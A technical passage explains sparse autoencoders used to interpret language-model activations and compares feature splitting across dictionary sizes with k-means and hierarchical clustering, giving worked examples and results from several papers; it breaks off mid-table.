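# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders viewed as hierarchical clustering

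## What are sparse autoencoders, clusters and cluster trees?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each internal state of the larger network as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Researchers hope that a person can say what each entry stands for. When they enlarge the dictionary, a broad entry tends to be replaced by several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Hierarchical clustering, a much older family of methods, similarly divides data into groups and the groups into subgroups. However, it places each data point in one group at each level, while a sparse autoencoder describes the point as a sum of several entries. The comparison depends on how much this difference matters, but the similarity suggests that a larger dictionary may simply divide the same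 space more finely.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called an activation. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked with Pythia-70M, a small model whose activations have 512 numbers each. One can picture each of these activations as a point in a 512-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

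Reading the list one number at a time, as if each neuron stood for something, rarely works in language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start instead from features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents, and suppose that each feature has its own direction in activation space. An activation is then a sum,

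$$x = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + a_3 w_3 + \dots$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is the amount of it present. A sentence that is in French and mentions a dog gets some of the French arrow plus some of the dog arrow. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the text; only the adding-up is simple. The best-known evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, state the idea as an approximation, under its usual name of the linear representation hypothesis.

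The sum can include more features than the space has dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions has only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Overlap causes interference, meaning that a measurement of one feature also picks up a little of every feature whose direction overlaps with it. Interference stays small when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together. High-dimensional spaces also help keep interference small, because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

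Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a toy network that had two dimensions for storing five features. With dense features, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

Shi and colleagues work through a small example with three feature directions in a plane, at 120° to one another, so that each pair has an inner product of −1/2. If only the first feature is present, in amount $t$, the activation's inner products with the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the feature amounts exactly. If all three features are present in equal amounts, they cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with none of the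 features using the activation alone.

Zeroing the negative numbers greatly improves recovery when two features lie on a single line and point opposite ways. A purely linear readout never recovers more than half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, but a readout that zeroes negatives recovers about 99% when each feature is independently present 1% of the time. Shi and colleagues also point out that a neuron with several unrelated triggers does not prove superposition. Perpendicular feature directions, which don't overlap, also produce such neurons when they sit at an angle to the neuron axes.

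### The sparse autoencoder

If the activations of a trained network really are sparse sums of this sort, the directions are still unknown. A sparse autoencoder is a way to estimate them from a large sample of activations. It has an encoder and a decoder, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write essentially as

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

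Here $x$ is the activation and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction. The autoencoder's units are called latents. The vector $z$ has one number for each latent, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of those numbers to zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder vector $d_i$ of latent $i$, so the reconstruction is a constant plus a weighted sum of decoder vectors, $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$. The number of latents is called the dictionary size, and it is usually much larger than the number of dimensions of $x$. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

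Much of the literature also calls latents "features". The two are worth distinguishing because a latent is part of the sparse autoencoder, while a feature is something in the network, and feature splitting casts doubt on whether they match.

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The left term is the squared reconstruction error. The right term penalizes using many latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In the early work of Bricken, Cunningham and their colleagues, $S(z)$ is the sum of the activities, known as the L1 penalty. The decoder vectors must then have a fixed length, usually 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activity and lengthening every decoder vector to match.

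A small case with invented numbers shows the parts at work. Let activations have two dimensions, let the constant be zero, and let the dictionary hold four latents with decoder vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$, $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, -1)$. Suppose the first latent has activity 2, the second has activity 5, and the other two are silent. The reconstruction is

$$2\,(1, 0) + 5\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2, 0) + (3, 4) = (5, 4).$$

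If the activation was $(5, 4)$, the error is zero.

$\sigma$ determines how the latents become silent. Suppose the encoder's weights and biases give the four latents the raw values 2, 5, 0.3 and −4. Three choices of $\sigma$ are common, and they treat the small value 0.3 differently.

| Function | Rule | Activities | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Negative values become zero | 2, 5, 0.3, 0 | (4.82, 4.24) |
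| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | Values below the threshold become zero | 2, 5, 0, 0 | (5, 4) |
| TopK, k = 2 | All but the k largest values become zero | 2, 5, 0, 0 | (5, 4) |

The ReLU lets the small value through. Lowering the latent's bias enough to block it also lowers the latent's activity on every input where it should fire. Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced JumpReLU autoencoders to avoid this tradeoff. The JumpReLU function is $\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = u\,H(u - \theta)$, where $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, so a value above the threshold $\theta$ passes through unchanged. Each latent has its own threshold.

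The L1 penalty causes a related problem by making activities too small. In the example, lowering the activity of 5 by a small amount $\delta$ adds $\delta^2$ to the squared error but reduces the penalty by $\lambda\delta$, so with the other activity fixed the loss is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the best value is 4.9 instead of the correct 5. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore penalise the number of active latents, not the size of their activities. This number is flat almost everywhere, so it has no slope for training to follow. They instead estimate how the *average* loss changes as a threshold moves, using the raw values near that threshold.

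TopK autoencoders drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the $k$ largest values, a method Makhzani and Frey (2014) proposed in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*. Gao and colleagues applied it to large language models, with reconstruction error as the main training objective. Makhzani and Frey found that when $k$ was small, individual units became tied to groups of training cases early in training, much as in k-means clustering. Units that were not tied to a group received no further adjustment and stayed dead. Dead latents are still a problem, and they make nominal dictionary sizes hard to compare. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest autoencoder with them.

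Current work still uses these forms with small changes. The autoencoders in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keep the largest values across a whole batch of activations, so one activation may use more latents than another. After training, a single fixed threshold shared by all latents replaces the ranking, which makes them JumpReLU autoencoders.

### L0 and explained variance

Researchers usually describe a trained sparse autoencoder by two numbers besides its size. L0 is the average number of latents active on one activation. In the example above it would be 2 under TopK; Gao and colleagues use values such as 32 and 128. Explained variance measures the quality of the reconstruction on a scale that does not depend on how large the activations happen to be:

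$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always answering with the mean scores 0. Gao and colleagues report the fraction that this formula subtracts from 1.

For a given dictionary size and training method, fewer active latents generally means a worse reconstruction. Neither number measures whether the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a dictionary with unlimited latents, only one active at a time, could have an entry for every possible activation. The reconstruction would be perfect but would reveal nothing about the structure of the space. An autoencoder can also score well even though its reconstructions make the network perform worse. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions from their 16-million-latent autoencoder,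 its text prediction fell to the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

### K-means and its cells

Clustering sorts points into groups without anyone labelling the points beforehand. K-means, the simplest widely used method, represents each group by its centroid, which is the mean of the points in it. The user picks the number of clusters $k$, and the algorithm looks for centroids $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ that make

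$$\sum_i \min_j \|x_i - \mu_j\|^2$$

small. This is the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centroid. The user guide scikit-learn's *Clustering*, which documents a Python library for machine learning, describes the procedure as a loop of two steps after an initial guess. Assign every point to its nearest centroid; then move every centroid to the mean of the points assigned to it. The loop ends when the centroids stop moving.

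For example, k-means can split the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10 into two groups, starting with centroids at 1 and 2. The first assignment step puts 1 in one group and the rest in the other, so the centroids move to 1 and 7. Now 2 is nearer to 1 than to 7, so it joins the first group, and the centroids move to 1.5 and 9.5. Nothing changes after that. The total squared distance from the numbers to their centroids is 1, compared with 65 to the overall mean of 5.5, so the two centroids explain about 98% of the variance.

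The loop always converges, but the result may be poor, so it is usually run several times from different starting points. The nearest-centroid rule also divides the whole space into cells, one per centroid, with flat boundaries halfway between neighbouring centroids (a Voronoi diagram), so even a point that wasn't in the original data belongs to a cell. According to scikit-learn's documentation, k-means handles long, thin groups and curved shapes poorly, because squared distance to a centre favours compact, round clusters.

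K-means thus describes an activation by a one-hot code, which records only the activation's cluster. If the centroid nearest to the earlier activation $(5, 4)$ is $(4.6, 4.3)$, k-means reconstructs the activation as that centroid, as it does every other activation in the cell. The two-latent sum also records how active each latent is, here 2 and 5. If the activation doubles to $(10, 8)$, the same two latents can still reconstruct it, with activities 4 and 10, but it may well fall in a different k-means cell.

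A cluster label records which region an activation is in, while an additive direction records how much of something is present. Because directions can be combined, ten independent yes-or-no properties need only ten directions, whereas a clustering that separates every combination needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ clusters. Latents resemble both, since a latent's activity is an amount but is zero outside a certain part of activation space. A latent that fired only in one small region, always at about the same strength, would act much like a cluster label. The equations are consistent with both descriptions, so finding out which fits better requires experiments on trained latents.

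### Cluster trees

Hierarchical clustering produces clusters at every level of detail at once. The bottom-up version starts with each point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. The result depends on how the distance between clusters is defined. Single linkage uses the distance between the nearest pair of points in the two clusters, complete linkage the farthest pair, and average linkage the mean over all pairs. Ward's method chooses the merge that least increases the total squared distance from points to their cluster means, which k-means also tries to minimize. The top-down version starts with all points in one cluster and divides it. Bisecting k-means does this by repeatedly choosing a cluster and splitting it using k-means with $k = 2$, until it reaches the number of clusters the user asked for.

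The result is usually drawn as a dendrogram, a tree with single points as leaves and the whole data set as the root. In a bottom-up tree, the height of each join shows how far apart two clusters were when they merged. Cutting the tree at any height gives a partition, a division of the data into non-overlapping groups. For these partitions to form a tree, each must refine every partition above it, so that each fine cluster lies wholly inside one coarse cluster (*Gromov-Hausdorff stability of linkage-based hierarchical clustering methods*, 2013). *Ultrametric Component Analysis with Application to Analysis of Text and of Emotion* (2013) gives the condition in terms of sets, requiring that if any two clusters in the hierarchy share a point, one contains the other.

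Separate runs of k-means need not meet this condition. For the numbers 1 to 6, the best two clusters are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and the best three are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. The cluster {3, 4} takes one number from each of the two larger clusters, so it is a child of neither. Bisecting k-means would instead split one of the larger clusters, for example {1, 2, 3} into {1, 2} and {3}. The resulting clusters are nested, but their total squared distance is 2.5, compared with 1.5 for the best three. Two sparse autoencoders of different sizes are like separate k-means runs when researchers train each from scratch, because nothing makes the larger dictionary refine the smaller.

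Researchers have long used cluster trees to study neural networks. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in a stream of 10,000 two- and three-word sentences. A recurrent network carries its internal state forward from each word to the next. Elman encoded each of the 29 vocabulary words as a string of bits with a single bit switched on, so the inputs contained no information about similarities between words such as "cat" and "mouse". After training, he recorded the activity of the 150 hidden units each time a word appeared, averaged the recordings for each vocabulary word, and ran hierarchical clustering on the 29 averages.

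The resulting tree separated verbs from nouns. Verbs were divided by whether they take a direct object, and nouns were divided into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns split into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. The inanimate nouns included groups for breakable and edible things. Elman called the hierarchy "soft" because some categories were far apart while others had blurred edges and marginal members.

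A clustering algorithm of this kind returns a tree for any data, so the evidence lies in how well the groups match known categories. Even a good match could arise without any learning, as Elman reports in a footnote that credits the point to Tony Plate. The hidden activity depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of one category tend to follow the same words, so their average activity could be similar even in an untrained network. One of Elman's own tests is consistent with this explanation. He replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", and ran the sentences through the network with no further training. "Zog" took the place of "man" in the tree, and since the network had not been trained on it, only the words around it could have put it there. The footnote recommends clustering the individual occurrences of each word, without averaging, and checking that occurrences of the same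 word lie closer to one another than to those of other words.

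## What happens to latents when the dictionary grows?

Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting in 2023, after training several sparse autoencoders on activations from the same one-layer transformer. Three of the dictionaries had 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents. The clearest example of splitting was base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, the middle one had three, and the largest had many more.

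The single latent in the smallest dictionary seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string, and the three in the middle dictionary together covered about the same tokens. One of the three fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two predicted nearly the same next tokens, but the digit latent gave much less weight to digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which merges neighbouring digits into a single token, so a token with one digit never comes just before another digit. Knowing that the current token is a digit therefore helps predict the next one, even in a random string.

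The third latent had no obvious rule. Its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces, was the first clue that it responds to base64 strings that encode readable text. Its strongest examples contained stretches that decode to ordinary characters, while none of the strongest examples for the letter and digit latents did. Nobody had looked for this distinction, and a person dividing base64 by hand could easily have missed it. The three latents don't divide base64 by a single criterion, since two depend on the kind of token and the third on what the string encodes.

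Latents for technical writing split in a similar way. The smallest dictionary had three latents for tokens in technical settings, one of which fired most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose. The larger dictionaries had separate latents for "the" in machine learning, in abstract algebra and topology, and in writing about gravitation and field theory. They also had separate latents for "the" and "a", which precede slightly different nouns. The latents for narrower contexts predicted more specific words. The broad latent made generic words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely, while the machine-learning latent did the same for "dataset" and "classifier", and the gravitation latent for "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

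Splitting also explained some latents that had looked like mistakes. Small dictionaries had many latents that fired on only one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word, and on every instance of it. These latents seemed odd because the network can learn what usually follows a given token without using this layer. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many latents for the same "P", each firing in different contexts and favouring different continuations.

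### Matching latents across sizes

Researchers train each dictionary separately, so they have to compare latents to infer which came from which. Bricken and colleagues did this with masked cosine similarity. The cosine similarity between two latents' activities over many tokens is 1 when the activities are proportional and 0 when the latents never fire on the same token. Bricken and colleagues computed this similarity twice, once using only the tokens on which the first latent fires and once using only those on which the second fires, and took the larger result. They linked the latents if it exceeded about 0.4.

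The masking allows a narrow latent to match a much broader one. Suppose a broad latent fires on 100 tokens and a narrow one fires on 4 of them, both with activity 1 whenever they fire. Their similarity over all tokens is 4/(10 × 2) = 0.2, because most of the broad latent's activity falls where the narrow one doesn't fire, but their similarity over only the narrow latent's 4 tokens is 1.

However, the threshold is lenient. If all activities are equal, and the broad latent fires on a share $p$ of the narrow latent's tokens, the masked similarity is $\sqrt{p}$. The broad latent then needs to fire on only 16% of those tokens to reach a similarity of 0.4. So a link shows that two latents overlap, but not that one fires only where the other does, as a cluster tree would require. Bricken and colleagues chose the threshold to keep their graph small enough to draw, and they remark that even this graph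 was more complex than a tree. They also didn't rely only on this measure, since they found the refined "P" latents by inspection.

In a second comparison, Bricken and colleagues combined the decoder vectors from all three dictionaries and plotted them in two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The latents formed many clusters, including tight ones for base64 and Arabic script. Latents with related meanings thus have decoder vectors at small angles to one another, even when they come from dictionaries of different sizes. Because these are clusters of decoder vectors, they don't by themselves show that the activations fall into separate groups. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would reveal an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise.

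### Splitting in a production model

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported that feature splitting, seen earlier in a one-layer network, also occurs in Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of the model. A latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two latents in the next and eleven in the largest. These latents had decoder vectors close to the original's and stood for more specific concepts.

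The nominal sizes overstate how much these dictionaries grew. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That leaves roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents, so the largest had about 11 times as many live latents as the smallest, although its nominal size was 32 times as large. The San Francisco split is a single example, and Templeton and colleagues don't report how many latents split this way.

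Templeton and colleagues also found latents that had no broader predecessor. The two larger dictionaries contained a group of latents about earthquakes, but the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary were unrelated to earthquakes. To see which concepts were missing, they checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common concepts usually had their own latent and rare ones usually did not. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is roughly one mention in every 12 million tokens.

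Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. The reconstruction may still contain information about something that has no latent of its own, because several latents can identify it together. In their example, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City.

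Missing latents can still matter in practice. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted texts with unusual combinations of properties in a collection of documents and used latents to look for them. A dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, recovered none of the planted correlations, probably because it often lacked the relevant latents. For example, it had none with "Croatian" or "Slavic" in the label.

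### Splitting in text embeddings

Splitting also occurs in autoencoders trained on the output of embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) embedded the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers. They trained separate TopK autoencoders on each collection and compared dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents. They matched every latent in a larger dictionary to the latent in the smaller one with the most similar decoder vector.

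The astrophysics dictionaries showed several patterns:

- All three sizes had a latent for periodicity in astronomical data. The larger ones added narrower latents, including one for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars (galaxies with a jet pointing towards Earth) that appeared only at 9,216.
- A latent for O-type stars, which are very hot and bright, appeared once in each dictionary, with decoder similarities above 0.98. It recurred without splitting.
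- In the largest dictionary, a latent for luminous blue variables, a type of star, had two apparent siblings. One stood for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models, which describe the universe, and the other for Lyman break galaxies. Neither has much to do with the stars, and O'Neill and colleagues suspect that the match came from the similar acronyms LBV, LTB and LBG.

The last case shows that a nearest-neighbour search finds a "parent" for every latent, whether or not it has one, much as hierarchical clustering returns a tree for any data. O'Neill and colleagues also raised the number of active latents from 16 to 32 to 64 as the dictionaries grew, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dictionary size. When they held the number at 16, more than 1,100 latents from the smallest dictionary had matches with similarity above 0.95 in both larger ones. That count fell sharply when more latents could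 be active.

### Stitching two dictionaries together

All these comparisons rest on similarity, which can't distinguish a latent that represents old information in finer detail from one that adds new information. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) introduced a more direct test called stitching. They move latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measure whether the reconstruction gets better or worse. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. L0 stayed between 35 and 44, so the dictionaries differed in little besides size.

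Stitching is possible because a reconstruction is a sum. If $S$ is the set of latents kept from the small dictionary and $L$ the set brought in from the large one, the stitched reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i + \sum_{j \in L} z'_j d'_j,$$

where the marks distinguish the large dictionary's activities and decoder vectors. The constant $b$ is a weighted average of the two original constants, which were almost identical anyway. Each latent keeps its own encoder weights, so it fires on the same inputs and to the same degree as before.

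The procedure has four steps:

1. For each latent in the large dictionary, compute the cosine similarity of its decoder vector with every decoder vector in the small one, and keep the highest value.
2. If the highest value is below a threshold, classify the latent as novel. Otherwise, classify it as a reconstruction latent, meaning that it is a near copy or a refined version of something in the small dictionary. The threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2.
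3. Add the novel latents to the small dictionary.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to all the small-dictionary latents whose similarity to it exceeds the threshold. Wherever the links join latents into a group, remove the group's small-dictionary members and insert the large-dictionary ones.

Step 4 swaps latents because adding a duplicate would increase the reconstruction error. Suppose the small dictionary already reconstructs the right amount of some direction, say 5. A second latent with the same decoder vector and activation brings the total to 10, which raises the squared error from 0 to 25. Adding a latent that supplies something missing lowers the error instead.

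Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the same work, report what happened when they added each of the 1,536 latents of one dictionary separately to the dictionary of 768:

| Latents from the larger dictionary | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (similarity 0.7 or less) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (similarity above 0.7) | 281 | 598 |

Decoder vector similarity thus predicts the effect well for novel latents, 96% of which lowered the error. It is less reliable for reconstruction latents, because about a third of them (281) also lowered the error even though the small dictionary already had a similar latent. There is therefore no sharp boundary between refining existing latents and adding new information.

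By this count, 657 of the 1,536 latents were novel, or 43%. The introduction to the same account gives a figure of about 35% for an unspecified pair of dictionaries. Both figures depend on the threshold, which Bussmann and Leask call somewhat arbitrary. They chose 0.7 because the typical effect of adding a latent changes from helpful to harmful around there. For two dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B, Leask and colleagues found this change at about 0.4. The proportion of novel latents is therefore a rough measure, but retraining alone doesn't explain it. Between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, so only 6% would count as novel.

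Adding all 657 novel latents to the 768-latent dictionary at once reduced its error by almost 10%. Switching to the full 1,536-latent dictionary reduces the error by 18%, from 2.72 to 2.22, so the novel latents alone achieved about half of the improvement. But adding them also raised L0, because the small dictionary's own latents all remained active.

By contrast, almost all the swaps in step 4 lowered L0, since the larger dictionary can represent similar content with fewer active latents. Most individual swaps also raised the error, although the average effect over a whole transition was an improvement. By alternating additions and swaps, Leask and colleagues moved gradually from 768 latents to 12,288, through three intermediate sizes. Some reconstruction latents closely matched several small-dictionary latents at once. A second autoencoder trained on the decoder vectors could often break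 latents down into simpler parts.

Reconstruction latents include the classic cases of splitting. In a comment on their account, Bussmann and Leask describe a latent for days of the week in the 768-latent dictionary that split into one latent for each day in the 49,152-latent dictionary. Its decoder vector appeared to lie close to the mean of the seven day latents' vectors. Similarly, when a k-means cluster divides cleanly, its centroid is the average of the new clusters' centroids, weighted by their sizes.

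### Why growth is not only subdivision

Novel latents fit the clustering picture much less well. K-means cells already cover the whole space, so a new centroid's cell can only take space from existing cells if the other centroids stay fixed. But when a novel latent is added, the old latents remain as active as before, and the new one reconstructs part of the activation that they missed.

One of Bussmann and Leask's examples is a latent for the phrase "make sure" in the 1,536-latent dictionary. The closest latents in the 768-latent dictionary concerned "suggest" and "note", "surely" and "no doubt", and "protect" and "security", with similarities of only 0.30 to 0.35. The smaller dictionary's error averaged 2.70 when the "make sure" latent was inactive and 3.29 when it was active. The larger dictionary's error rose only about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. So the smaller dictionary reconstructed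 these activations badly, and the new latent corrected part of that error rather than splitting off from a broader latent.

A defender of the clustering view could argue that the two descriptions are compatible. Some latents in the small dictionary presumably fired on "make sure", so the new latent's firing set may lie inside an older one even though its direction is new. Every refinement also adds some information, as the 281 helpful reconstruction latents show. But firing sets alone don't describe the growth, because two dictionaries could divide the activations in the same way and still differ in how much of each activation they recover.

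### Measurements from 2026

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) followed latents across many dictionary sizes. They trained TopK autoencoders on two recent embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using 90 million texts. Each dictionary was twice the size of the one before, from 512 latents up to 131,072. For each latent in a smaller dictionary, they checked whether it had a one-to-one match in every larger dictionary, with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7.

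For dictionaries of 4,096 latents, the answer was yes for 73% of the Gemini latents and 69% of the Nemotron ones. If narrower latents always replaced broad ones, these shares should be much lower. Matching by activity instead of direction gave 60% and 66%. Peng and colleagues also compared how often latents fire, and found that larger dictionaries had about as many broad latents as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones. By contrast, k-means clusters only became smaller as their number increased. This clear difference between the two methods has so far been shown only for embeddings of whole texts, and Peng and colleagues name activations inside language models as a natural next test.

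Some broad latents did split, and a few later came back. Peng and colleagues followed a Gemini latent for inputs that begin with the letter "a" and measured the share of inputs with each two-letter beginning on which it fired:

| Dictionary size | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a dictionary size of 2,048, separate latents fired on most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" cases, and the broad latent usually didn't. When a parent latent fails to fire where its child does, this is called absorption. At 131,072, the narrow latents were still there, but the broad one fired on nearly everything again. The broad latent's decoder vector had hardly changed at 2,048, so matching latents by decoder direction can miss a large change in when they fire.

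The dip depended largely on L0. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents in the small dictionaries and 128 in the largest. When they allowed 128 in the small ones as well, the broad latent no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a related effect with the dictionary size fixed at about 65,000 latents. When a child latent for a letter fired, its parent also fired 41% of the time at an L0 of 40 and 91% of the time at an L0 of 160. The same pair of latents can thus look like two separate clusters or like a cluster and its subcluster, depending on how many latents can be active.

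The sparsity setting can also determine whether the number of features keeps growing with the dictionary. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested this on networks of 64 neurons trained on an artificial task that limits the number of meaningful features. With a moderate L1 penalty, the number of features found levelled off as the dictionaries grew from 32 latents to 1,024. With a weak penalty, it kept rising at every size tested, which the researchers interpret as splitting that reflects no real structure.

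Two recent sets of published dictionaries are harder to compare this way. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) offers dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 latents for two of Alibaba's Qwen models, but the larger ones also use 100 active latents instead of 50. Google's Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries of 16,000 and 262,000 latents for the Gemma 3 models. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) explains that their training method uses nested sizes, scoring the reconstruction from the first latents in the list alone, then from progressively longer portions. This pushes the early latents towards broad, reusable concepts and leaves specific ones to the rest, so a progression from coarse to fine in these dictionaries comes partly from their design.

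## In what exact sense does a sparse autoencoder generalise k-means?

Sparse autoencoders and k-means both describe activations with a list of learned vectors, chosen to make the squared reconstruction error small. K-means uses one vector per activation and always adds it in the same amount, while a sparse autoencoder can add several vectors in varying amounts. *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) described clustering as an extreme kind of sparse representation, in which each data point is represented by a single dictionary vector with a coefficient of one.

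### One active latent

Suppose that exactly one latent is active on each activation, always with activity 1, and that the decoder's constant is zero. If latent $j$ is the active one, the reconstruction is simply its decoder vector $d_j$. If the encoder always picks the latent with the nearest decoder vector, the total error is

$$\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2 = \sum_i \min_j \|x_i - d_j\|^2,$$

which is the k-means objective with decoder vectors in place of centroids. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, give this reduction for sparse autoencoders. They replace the encoder with a function that outputs 1 for one latent and 0 for the rest, and they drop the sparsity penalty, which would be the same for every activation anyway.

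Now let the activity vary, and let the decoder vectors have length 1. The best activity for latent $j$ is $d_j \cdot x$, if that is positive, and the remaining squared error is $\|x\|^2 - (d_j \cdot x)^2$. The best latent is therefore the one whose decoder vector has the smallest angle with $x$, however far $x$ is from the origin. So the method groups points along rays rather than around centres. Aharon and colleagues call this kind of coding gain-shape vector quantisation.

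The two rules can group the same points differently. Take the points (5, 0), (4, 3), (15, 0) and (12, 9). The best k-means solution with two clusters groups the two points nearer the origin and the two farther from it, with a total squared distance of 50. Grouping the points by direction would give 100. But an autoencoder with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) groups them by direction and reconstructs all four exactly, using activities of 5 and 15 in each group.

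This difference matters for splitting because k-means may assign weak and strong cases of one feature to separate centroids, while a single autoencoder latent covers both.

K-SVD, the algorithm that Aharon and colleagues introduced, handles the general case in which each data point may use several dictionary vectors. Like k-means, it alternates between two steps:

1. With the dictionary fixed, find a sparse combination of dictionary vectors for each data point.
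2. Update the dictionary vectors one at a time. For each vector, take the data points that use it, subtract what the other vectors contribute to them, and find the single direction that best fits the remainder. Update the vector's coefficients at the same time.

The second step uses a singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix calculation. If each point uses only one vector, there are no contributions from other vectors to subtract. If the coefficient must also be 1, the best vector is the mean of the group, as in k-means. K-SVD is named by analogy with k-means because it computes $K$ SVDs per round, where k-means computes $K$ means. *Efficient Dictionary Learning via Very Sparse Random Projections* (2015) uses this special case to prove guarantees for a compressed version of K-SVD. Aharon and colleagues also suggested growing the dictionary during training in a tree-based scheme,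 but did not test this.

### The encoder as a nearest-centroid rule

K-SVD searches for a good combination separately for each data point. A sparse autoencoder instead computes one score for each latent, $w_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $w_i$ is the latent's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_i$ is its bias. A top-1 autoencoder keeps only the latent with the largest score. This rule can reproduce the nearest-centroid rule exactly, because

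$$\|x - \mu\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\left(\mu \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu\|^2\right).$$

The term $\|x\|^2$ is the same for every centroid, so the nearest centroid is the one with the largest bracket. An encoder computes the bracket if $w = \mu$ and $b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu\|^2$.

For example, take the centroids (2, 0) and (0, 1) and the point (1, 1):

| Centroid | Squared distance | Score with bias | Score without bias |
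|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 |

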